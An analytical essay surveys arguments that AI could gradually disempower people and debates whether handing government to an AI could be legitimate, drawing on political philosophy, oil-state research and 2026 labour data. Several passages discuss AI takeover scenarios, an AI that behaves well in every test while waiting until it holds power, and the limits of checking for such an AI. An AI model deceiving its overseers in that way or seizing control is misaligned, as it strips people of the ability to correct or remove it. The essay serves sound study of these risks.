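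Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because they cannot function without people's work, taxes, consent and thought. AI can replace much of what people contribute. Firms and states that replace people sooner will tend to outcompete those that hold back, and people who have lost influence over the economy will find it harder to keep their influence over the state and culture. By the time most people object, they may have no practical way to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could even end in human extinction, since an economy that did not need people might not leave them enough land and energy to live on.

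### Having a vote and being needed

People control institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also influence institutions without trying to. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and teach them to read. A café has to sell something that wage earners want, and a general has to treat soldiers well enough that they turn up. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Even autocrats have needed an educated workforce, and in South Korea and Taiwan the schooling they paid for helped bring about democracy two generations later.

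People could lose this influence without becoming poorer. In the hypothetical economy where AI raises output from 100 to 600 while wages stay at 60, suppose the state taxes all income at 30 per cent. Before AI, it collects 30, of which 18 comes from wages. A general strike would cost it nearly all of the 30, because the factories would stop too. After AI, it collects 180, and still only 18 comes from wages. A general strike would now cost it 18, which it could replace by raising the tax on owners from 30 per cent to about 33. Workers would have the same pay and votes as before, but the government would no longer have much reason to fear a strike.

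Many people already live decently even though the economy doesn't need their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet state pensions are the largest item in Britain's welfare budget, because pensioners vote and most people think the old deserve support. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who expect to grow old themselves and whose support every government needs. Voting has never been tested as a way to protect a population in which almost nobody's work is needed.

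Votes may also achieve less than people suppose. An online essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, challenges the claim that institutions already serve people fairly well. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Average and affluent Americans agreed on most of those questions, which makes the finding less bleak. But if Gilens and Page are even partly right, the argument about being needed becomes more worrying. Americans get roads and schools even though their votes seem to have little independent effect, so politicians probably have some other reason to provide them, a reason that AI might remove.

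### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already rely largely on income that does not come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the rents they collect from oil, gas or minerals. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested three explanations of how such wealth might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as wider education, that usually help democracy develop. Ross found at least limited support for all three.

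The pattern extended beyond the Middle East and was clearest in poor countries, according to Developing World Politics' *The Paradox of Plenty and Democracy* (2012). Ross reviewed later research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and considered the evidence robust that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last. He has also written, as quoted in The Dish's *The Resources To Prevent Democracy* (2014), that no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960.

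Other researchers doubt that oil keeps dictators in power. A dictator who ruins every other industry will make a country look dependent on oil, even if the oil did nothing to keep the dictator in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil held democracy back. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. Even this later link does not appear in every reasonable version of the statistical analysis. If the link is real, it depends on the state itself receiving the money, so a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would be in the same position as the oil states.

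In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Once AI does the work, governments would have no financial reason to fund human teachers, even if parents still wanted them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

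Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently, though. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 a head per year from natural resources. In 1971, 159 of every 1,000 children born in Oman died young, and by 2010 only 9 did. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers such as Oman's faced a credible threat of revolt and provided hospitals and schools to placate people. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that surveillance and cheap armed drones could free future rulers from that threat.

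Optimists' favorite exception is Norway, which has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found the oil. Other established democracies with oil, such as Canada, also stayed democratic, so the record is more reassuring for established democracies like Denmark than for dictatorships.

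But Norway is only a partial test of the argument. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, so the government still needs Norwegians' taxes for much of the rest. In the hypothetical AI economy, wages supply only a tenth of revenue. Norway also relies on Norwegians to run its ministries and defend its borders, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. AI could do those jobs too, and it won't run out as oil does. The oil states therefore give a fair idea of the incentives, but they probably understate how far a government using AI could do without its people.

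### Competition to replace people

Competition can push people out of decisions even if nobody wants that. Suppose two insurers each use AI to settle a million claims a year, and it costs £6 to have a person check a decision. One insurer checks every decision and spends £6 million a year. The other checks one in fifty and spends £120,000, so the first insurer's policies cost more. If customers choose by price, the first insurer will have to cut its checks or lose business.

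Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace people with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system almost at once, whereas a loan officer takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes on staff and give them rest breaks, but software requires neither. Expectations also speed up the replacement. A student who thinks AI will do most translation studies something else, and ten years later an agency that wants human translators can't find them. States compete too, and a country that insists on human commanders may fear an enemy whose weapons can fire without human orders.

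But governments often stop this sort of race. Airlines would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators require two, so no airline can gain an advantage by dropping one. Insurance regulators could likewise require both insurers to check one claim in ten. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules help but expect them to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Countries without the rule may also grow faster and overtake those that have it.

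That reply is strong for armies and export industries. It is weaker for most of the governing functions, because local offices don't lose customers when they keep human officials. A resident of Leeds, for example, can't apply to another country for planning permission. A council that is short of money may still cut its planners, but voters could decide to pay for them.

### How losses spread

People who lost economic power could try to regain it through the state, most obviously with a universal income, but they would then depend on the state for most of their money. In the hypothetical economy, restoring workers' old share of income would mean taking 300 from the owners. Workers would then receive 360 in all, with five pounds in every six coming from the government. The government would no longer depend on workers for revenue, and a minister who disliked a protest could threaten their payments.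 Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since redistribution repairs the economy only by relying more heavily on the state, just when the state has less reason to care about voters.

Companies can also use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An AI company would have larger profits and a product that many people talk to every day.

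The argument about culture is the most speculative. Until now, beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat material themselves, so a harmful idea might outlast its human believers. Kulveit and colleagues' main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and researchers found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually train their models not to behave like it.

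A milder outcome is easier to believe: human culture could flourish but have hardly any effect on what AI systems and their owners do. Many Indigenous peoples in North America are in a similar position. They have more artists, better tools and a larger audience than before, yet little influence over the states around them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People in them lose their jobs and influence, but hardly anyone joins a union, sabotages a data centre or votes for a party that promises to ban AI managers. Real societies do resist. In July 2026, for example, demonstrators marched against AI in San Francisco, as a photograph in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) shows. Jedlička still expects the mere anticipation of superintelligence to cause serious conflict, perhaps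 before the technology arrives.

He is right that a model of politics should include opposition. But opposition counts as a correction only if it wins something, and a march does not show that it will. Timing also matters, because a strike is a real threat while employers still need the workers, but the same strike ten years later might go almost unnoticed.

### Loyal AI advisers

People in such a society might also have help that no earlier generation had. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser as capable as the one the best lobbyist uses, a nurse's adviser could warn her that a dull-looking procurement bill would leave her union powerless in five years. It could also find the two million other people the bill would hurt and help them agree on a response. This seems a better answer to the gradual disempowerment argument than trusting people to notice in time, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves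 list AI delegates that speak for people among the possible remedies.

It depends first on whether the advisers are loyal. Nisan Stiennon, formerly of OpenAI, warns that the methods for aligning AI with the people it serves work imperfectly, and that developers will probably not fix this before AI becomes powerful (Stiennon, 2026). The nurse's adviser would also come from a company that might favour the procurement bill.

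Even perfectly loyal advice could make things worse. The careful insurer's adviser would tell it to drop the checks to avoid bankruptcy, and the student's adviser would tell her not to become a translator. Each would be right about its own client, but together they would speed up the replacement of people. To prevent that, the advisers would have to arrange binding agreements, and someone with power would have to enforce them.

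Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that England's landed aristocracy lost its dominance to industrialists in a similar change, despite starting from a very strong position. The landowners must have seen industry growing, yet in 1846 a Parliament still full of them repealed the tariffs that had kept up the price of their grain. The comparison suggests that owning some shares may not protect people's influence. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since the landowners lost out slowly, to other human beings, and many of their descendants are still rich.

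### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI that makes these outcomes seem likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners had rebuilt them around production lines and trained staff to work differently.

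Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and people slowly changing how they work. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and the limits are strict where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a parent will mistreat a child, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old.

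Hospitals have good reason for such caution. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI as it improves, with a growing share of human work spent controlling it. They think institutions will have time to adapt, as stock exchanges did when they adopted new limits on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010. Automated trading probably played a part in that crash. They consider this course the most likely but not certain, and decline to predict what comes after it.

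The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on speed, so slow adoption would not refute it. A change that takes forty years gives legislatures more time to act, but it also lets each generation get used to what the last one gave up. The disagreement is about whether people employed to control AI would have any control. The reviewer with 72 seconds for each housing decision has such a job, and her agency could employ her for decades without her changing many decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on institutions giving reviewers like her the time and authority to do the job properly.

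Events since they wrote have partly supported their account and partly contradicted it. They described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Their account fits government much better, where Britain's consultation tool and Albania's AI minister have made slow progress. But the US Department of Transportation was losing staff even as it prepared to draft rules with AI, so an agency can lose the people who would control the technology before it is proven to work.

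### Jobs in 2026

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that ten years later the United States has too few radiologists and that some patients wait more than a month. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, so the shortage did not come from a failure to use AI.

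The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain this by distinguishing tasks from jobs. Reading a scan is a task, but a radiologist's job also includes checking the patient's history, judging how urgent the case is, explaining the result to other doctors and signing the report. AI that does one of these tasks well can leave the others to people, and may make the people who do them more valuable. Radiology makes this argument look slightly stronger than it is, because an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway. But Chicago Booth Review reports the same broad pattern elsewhere, with whole occupations surviving as AI changes the work. Generative AI has, however, spread faster than personal computers or the internet did.

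A technology can spread quickly but have small effects if people use it only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The gap between adoption and use has probably narrowed since then.

These facts count against forecasts of rapid mass unemployment, such as Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, though that period has not ended. They are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified, illustrative model, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. In Restrepo's model, wages do not collapse at all. Healthy employment in 2026 is what we would expect early in the Kulveit model, but also if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

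Workers may also lose meaning in their work and bargaining power before they lose their jobs. The economist Joshua Gans argues in a July 2026 paper that when a company shows that a machine can do a task, the people who still do it find their work less meaningful, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026). Bargaining power could fade in the same way, because a shipping firm's clerks are unlikely to strike if they know that software could quickly replace them. Employment figures would not show this loss while the clerks still had their jobs.

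People do care about losing their work, however. In a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which SmarterArticles also describes, one in five workers said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. That is a large group with a reason to resist, and most of them can still do so while employed.

### Dean Ball and the "silent consensus"

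Dean Ball of OpenAI used the state of the job market to argue against the idea that people are bound to lose control in a Harvard lecture in October 2026, which he published in adapted form the next month (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. Most of those who expect this do not think it is good, he argued, but only "share the intuition that it is inevitable".

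In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage into an age of powerful AI inevitable. Someone could agree and still think that people will remain in charge. The claim that people will inevitably lose control depends on the further argument that AI runs organisations better than people do, and that organisations run by people therefore lose to those run by AI.

Ball told his audience that he despised the silent consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". That is what he wants, and people who expect the outcome but regret it could say the same. His evidence is that people who expect it have been wrong about the pace. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and far more loss of human control by now. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a real example of this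 mistake.

Still, a prediction that has missed its date may yet come true, so the delay is no reason to relax. Employment would be better evidence for Ball if it had stayed steady in jobs where AI could already do all the work at lower cost. Radiology is not yet such a job, and few others are.

Ball has a stronger point about the effect of believing that human control is doomed. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. If the people who build AI expect humans to lose control, they have little reason to design products or institutions that would preserve it, which helps bring about the loss they expect. Ball complained that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". Kulveit and colleagues say much the same, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan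 for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also opposes a handover, thinks that rejecting one achieves little without such a plan. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that once superintelligence exists, very strong forces will push towards a handover, and all the known alternatives look even worse in some way. He concludes that developers who cannot find a good plan should not build superintelligence. Ball would prefer people to use AI to extend their own abilities, but a minister whose AI adviser makes her more capable could also end up never overruling it.

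Ball conceded, according to The Harvard Crimson, that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". He presumably had in mind principles such as free trade between private parties. A government that let everyone buy from the cheapest seller would then be letting AI companies take over the economy through voluntary purchases.

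That condition had not come about by the start of December 2026, judging by the losses in Andon Labs' short trial of AI-run companies. But people could lose control of companies that never become autonomous in Ball's sense. For example, a chain of 200 pharmacies might have a human board of seven and an AI system that recommends which branches to close and whom to hire. After six good years, the directors might approve everything it proposes. No autonomous company would have outcompeted anyone, and all seven directors would still have their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Either measure would show a change at the pharmacy chain that would not appear in employment statistics.

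## Whether a deliberate handover could be legitimate

A society could also hand over power on purpose, after an open debate and a vote. People would then know they were giving up control. But the vote would still have to give the AI legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, because ruling well doesn't give it that right by itself. A neighbour who took charge of a badly run household uninvited might improve it a great deal, but the family would have no duty to obey him.

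The best-known defence of a deliberate handover is Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of Earth even at humans' expense, and almost everyone who works on AI safety opposes them. Handoverists want people to keep putting human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

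Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories share some version of his view, as do a larger share of people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression from conversations rather than a survey, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote it.

### The state as a service provider

Alexander argues that the state provides services, machines may take over services, and so machines may take over the work of legislators. The argument is hard to dismiss because opponents must explain what sets legislators apart. They can't say that legislators understand the laws they pass, since many vote on bills they have not read. The claim that voters watch legislators closely is also weak, since so many hold safe seats. Delay may also lead to avoidable deaths. If an AI legislature would pass road safety laws that saved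 2,000 people a year, keeping the human one for another decade would lead to 20,000 avoidable deaths.

But customers can usually cancel a service. A town that hires a firm to collect its rubbish can hire a different one when the contract ends. Taken literally, the comparison with a service supports delegating law-making to an AI for as long as people are satisfied, but handing it over permanently needs further justification.

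How much more depends on the version. Parekh lists Alexander's five in order of how much control they would give to AI:

1. **Kemalist AI.** The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of his secular state and forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave daily politics to people and step in only when they broke the basic rules.
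2. **President Claude.** An AI holds the highest office. The research organisation Forethought uses the same label for AI representatives whom people elect.
3. **Parliament of Angels.** This suggests a legislature of many virtuous AIs in place of a single ruler.
4. **Night Watchman.** Political philosophers use this name for a minimal state that only protects people from force and fraud.
5. **God.** A godlike AI has no fixed office and no fixed limits.

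A night watchman AI would govern less than a president, yet it ranks near the top of the scale, possibly because nobody could vote it out. It would have to stop people from building dangerous rival AIs, so it could hardly let those people switch it off.

Teslo thinks Alexander favours the godlike version. Once people were satisfied that such an AI was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and he suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. For a more concrete account of a handover, Teslo points to *AI 2040*. Some of the most prominent people in AI safety wrote this proposal, which makes it harder to treat handover as one essayist's thought experiment.

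An elected President Claude who could lose the next election would not be a handover at all, provided that a human winner could actually take over. So it is possible to accept that version and reject the godlike one. To get all the way to a ruler that people cannot remove, the case needs roughly these premises:

- The state's right to rule comes from the services it provides.
- Whoever would provide them best may therefore rule.
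- AI would provide them best, including law-making.
- People can check that the AI means well.
- They would agree to its rule.
- No safer arrangement would last.

The claim that AI would govern best is more plausible for forecasting floods than for deciding whom to protect from them. But for the sake of argument, we can assume the AI is as good as its supporters hope.

### Joseph Raz on authority

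The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most careful account of the state as a service in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that an authority normally has a rightful claim to someone's obedience if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its orders than by judging for herself. For example, a farmer who shares a river with forty others has good reason to leave enough water for everyone in a drought. If she stops pumping at the right time in only six weeks out of ten by her own judgment, but in nine by following the river board's orders, then on his account the board has authority over her pumping. She should also replace her own estimate with the board's order, because weighing one against the other would bring back some of her mistakes.

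A superintelligence would pass this test on many subjects. Raz did not think any government had authority over everyone about everything. In one of his examples, an expert pharmacologist may be outside the government's authority on drug safety, since she would do no better by obeying. But a superintelligence might know more than she does, so this limit would protect people much less from an AI than from a government.

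Two other parts of Raz's account give opponents stronger arguments. An authority is supposed to help people act on reasons that already apply to them, and the farmer has such a reason to share the water. But when three councillors want three different projects and can afford only one, there may be no mistake for an authority to correct. They still need some way to settle the matter, and Raz agreed that settling such matters is a large part of what authorities do. A vote or a coin toss could settle it too, though, so superior intelligence gives the AI no special claim to decide.

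In a 2006 article, Raz also made explicit that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Few people would let a machine choose their husband, even if the marriages it arranged lasted longer. The two sides disagree, more or less, about whether a country's direction is a matter of this kind, like marriage, or one where deciding correctly is more important, like river levels, and the service account leaves that question open.

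### Estlund's reply to expert rulers

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know those answers better than others, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat, but she has no authority to order him to eat it.

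Estlund's positive requirement is that nobody may hold power over others without a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Rule by the well educated fails this requirement because a reasonable person could suspect that educated people share some bias nobody has identified yet. A reasonable person could also suspect an unidentified bias in a model that one company trained. A devout nurse and a secular economist might agree that the model forecasts hospital demand better than anyone, but disagree about whether it is wise on assisted dying.

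Part of Estlund's objection is weaker when the expert is a machine. A law that treats one citizen as wiser than her neighbour is insulting, but few people feel insulted when a computer beats them at chess. So a reasonable citizen could accept an AI's superiority on matters of fact more readily than a professor's, though the suspicion about its values would remain.

Another of Estlund's ideas supports the case for a handover. He thinks an authority can bind people who have refused it, if it was wrong of them to refuse. If a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash and he says no, Estlund thinks he still has a duty to obey her. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence could cure cancer and prevent wars, voters who rejected its rule might be acting wrongly, and their refusal might not free them from its authority.

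But the attendant's authority lasts an hour and covers one task that any decent passenger can see the need for. Curing cancer requires laboratories, money and permission to run trials, all of which a parliament could give an AI while keeping its own powers. Preventing wars is a harder case, since an AI that could stop a war would need some power over armies. Even there, the example supports authority only over a particular danger, not over unrelated parts of government.

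### Taking part and understanding

John Danaher built on Estlund in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is his word for government organised around computer algorithms. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if the people who live under the decisions can take part and follow the reasoning. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either, which threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better and nobody misuses private data.

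Danaher considers two remedies. People could resist by refusing to let algorithms make public decisions. He doubts that they would, because the systems are spreading fast and giving up their benefits would be a loss, and sometimes wrong. Or people could accommodate the algorithms and try to keep a meaningful part in the process. Officials could review decisions, but the more complex the system, the less they can follow. People could improve their own minds with technology, though perhaps not quickly enough to keep up. Citizens could use their own devices to watch those in power, which would produce more information without making the algorithms easier to understand. People could also work with the machines for as long as they still had something to add. Danaher concludes that neither remedy is likely to work without putting other valuable things at risk.

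Ten years later, his worry about understanding has lost some of its force, because a language model can explain a law to anyone who asks. But its explanation may not describe how it reached the decision. Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari argued in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022) that this is enough to undermine the legitimacy of official decisions, because the public has to be able to see the reasons behind them and machine learning hides them.

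It seems too strict to call rule illegitimate only because it is opaque. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Voters in a secret ballot give none either, and 400 members of a parliament may support the same bill for 400 different reasons, some of them discreditable. People still accept the results, partly because they can appeal against a verdict, and can vote out a government at the next election without first working out what its members were thinking. Opacity does more damage when people have no other way to correct the ruler, as would be the case after a handover.

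The loss of participation is harder to repair with a better model. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Despain Zhou (2026) compares Alexander's essay to smaller things that gave him the same feeling. One was a talk by someone he had wanted to hear, whose slides Claude had obviously written. Another was a world record for a computer-assisted run of *Pokémon Blue*, set by a friend who had never run the game and had spent a couple of days prompting Claude. The record was a good outcome, but the friend had little to do with it. In much the same way, good laws that an AI made for a country would hardly be its citizens' achievement.

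But most citizens already leave law-making to others. One reader of a Forethought essay comments that citizens might live freer lives under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius".

### Pettit's kindly master

Philip Pettit's work on freedom applies directly to that emperor. *Republicanism* (1997) describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave gets up when he likes, marries whom he likes and keeps what he earns. Pettit thinks he is plainly unfree, because everything he enjoys depends on the master's continuing goodwill. The master could change his mind tomorrow, so a sensible slave will watch his mood and flatter him a little. Pettit defines freedom as living without anybody having that sort of unchecked power over you. If it meant only that nobody interferes with you, the slave would be as free as anyone.

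An AI ruler that people cannot remove looks much like the kindly master. Even if it left them alone in every matter they cared about, they would still hold their rights at its discretion and would have reason to be careful about what they said to it.

Supporters of a handover can reasonably reply that a human master might turn cruel, while a properly built AI could not. If its values could never change, nobody would have to flatter it. People do not feel enslaved by gravity, although it has complete power over them and they have no say in it. But unlike gravity, an AI ruler would make choices every day, such as whom to tax, and whoever fixed its values would have made many of those choices in advance for people not yet born. Pettit's test is whether people control the power they live under, so a reliable ruler that they do not control still fails it.

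Critics of his account point out that any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on someone, so by its standard everybody is always unfree. The usual answer is that the police and the courts would stop or at least punish the neighbours. In a democracy, voters and rival institutions can in turn restrain or punish the police and the courts, but after a full handover no one could do this to the AI.

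Pettit objects to the arrangement itself, so his objection applies however well the AI behaves. A supporter of the handover can still decide that freedom in Pettit's sense is worth giving up for enough health and safety. That choice would be much easier to defend if people could be certain what they were getting.

### Whether people could verify an AI's good intentions

Alexander's proposal applies only once people have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that. Another question is whose satisfaction counts, since a company's safety team might be satisfied long before a sceptical voter in another country.

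More testing won't settle whether an AI can be trusted with these powers. If an AI behaved well in all of 10,000 tests, statisticians would put the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, at about 3 in 10,000. An AI that made a million decisions a day could therefore still make about 300 bad ones.

That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real life, but no test can reproduce the most important situation, the period after a handover, when people can no longer retrain the AI or switch it off. An AI that wanted power for its own ends would have every reason to behave just like a good one until then.

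Suppose experts think an AI is 90 per cent likely to be good and 10 per cent likely to be waiting until it has power to behave badly. If both kinds would pass every test of behaviour, those odds stay the same however many tests the AI passes. The experts would need to look inside the model. Suppose they have a method of doing so that detects four out of five waiting AIs and wrongly flags one good AI in twenty. If the AI passes, the chance that it is waiting falls from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, or one in 44. That would be a remarkable achievement in AI safety, but many people would still refuse to hand over their country's government permanently at those odds.

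The AI would also have to stay good. The same Forethought reader who liked the idea of an Emperor Claudius objected mainly that alignment is difficult to verify "robustly, forever".

Some supporters of a handover want an AI that deliberately changes its values. In conversation with Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, because AIs could think about morality more carefully than people do. He believes that locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. There is some historical support for this, since a superintelligence that had preserved the moral beliefs of 1750 would have kept slavery. An essay from Forethought separates this point from the case for handover, because someone could oppose any handover but still want the AI to reflect on morality if a handover happened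 anyway.

Adelstein's version, however, makes it much harder to check whether the AI has gone wrong. If the AI announces that people have been wrong about something they all hold dear, it may have made a moral discovery or it may have gone wrong itself. People could not use their own values to tell which, because the AI was meant to go beyond those values. Opponents of slavery changed minds by arguing, petitioning and sometimes fighting, and the people they persuaded could later see for themselves that the old view had been wrong. An AI ruler could also try to persuade people, but if it had to succeed before acting, people would still hold a veto.

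### Whether people would agree

Lovely (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines, "nor would they if given the chance". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) calls handover mainstream among effective altruists, who are influential in AI safety, but "extremely unpopular" with the general public.

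Polls show mixed support for giving AI political power. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some national parliamentarians with an algorithm. The idea appealed to 51 per cent of Europeans and three-quarters of Chinese respondents, but only 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. In the university's survey two years earlier, only about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country.

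The wording probably explains much of the difference between those two results. Getting rid of some politicians is popular in itself, and an algorithm with a few dozen seats could still be outvoted. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, when most people had never talked to a capable AI.

Newer polls ask about superintelligence rather than who should govern. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. Of these, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either altogether or until it was proved safe and controllable, while 5 per cent backed fast development without regulation. The institute's wording may have influenced the answers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. More than 133,000 people have signed the institute's statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly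 supports building it.

None of these surveys measured support for giving a particular AI, with a known record, final authority over the state, which is what a referendum would decide. People might warm to the idea after an AI had governed well for ten years. At present, though, a handover by consent would need a very large change of opinion. If an AI helped to bring that change about, people could reasonably doubt that the new opinion was the public's own, given how well such systems persuade in experiments.

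Political philosophers have long doubted that people can validly consent to giving up this much power. John Locke thought nobody could agree to put himself under another's absolute power, because people don't have that power over their own lives to give. He also denied that a father's agreement could bind his children. John Stuart Mill would have let people do almost anything that harmed only themselves, but not sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. A vote for an AI that people could never remove would likewise give up the freedom to choose who governs, and most of the people it bound for life would have had no vote.

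### Whether any alternative would last

Supporters can reply that all this is irrelevant if every other path is worse. Mowshowitz (2026) opposes a handover, but in *Being Against Handoverism* he says that every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or would soon fall apart. He thinks most AI companies have nothing better to offer, though they realise that people don't want a handover. He says they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from the new AIs, will work out the rest.

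Mowshowitz tests this on a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to stay in charge by monitoring AI systems closely and by keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned AI becomes strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent of its kind. But Barak says the world is not on course to achieve this. It would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

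Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. That arrangement does not by itself determine who would stop some of the AIs from cooperating against people, or stop owners from quietly leaving every decision to their AIs.

Mowshowitz's exception deserves more attention than the rest of his list, because if it is possible not to build superintelligence, a handover is not the only path left. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one way a pause could begin. A leading laboratory would stop its research on making models more capable, define the pause in terms that suited its own organisation, and move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If other developers did not follow by a deadline, it would start training again, which limits what it risks by going first. The plan might well fail, since a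 rival could promise to pause and carry on in secret, or wait for the deadline to pass.

Alexander, the best-known defender of handover, does not treat it as the only thing worth trying. He objects to campaigners who want companies to stop whatever others do, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause.

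Even if every alternative really would collapse, necessity can usually justify taking power only for a limited time. In an emergency, the Roman republic appointed a dictator, who could give orders that no ordinary official could, and who was supposed to step down when he had finished the task or after six months at most. When Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, several senators thought the republic was over and killed him within weeks. A country that faced an uncontrollable AI might have an equally good reason to give another AI emergency powers over computing and defence, but that reason would not justify letting the AI set income tax forty years later.

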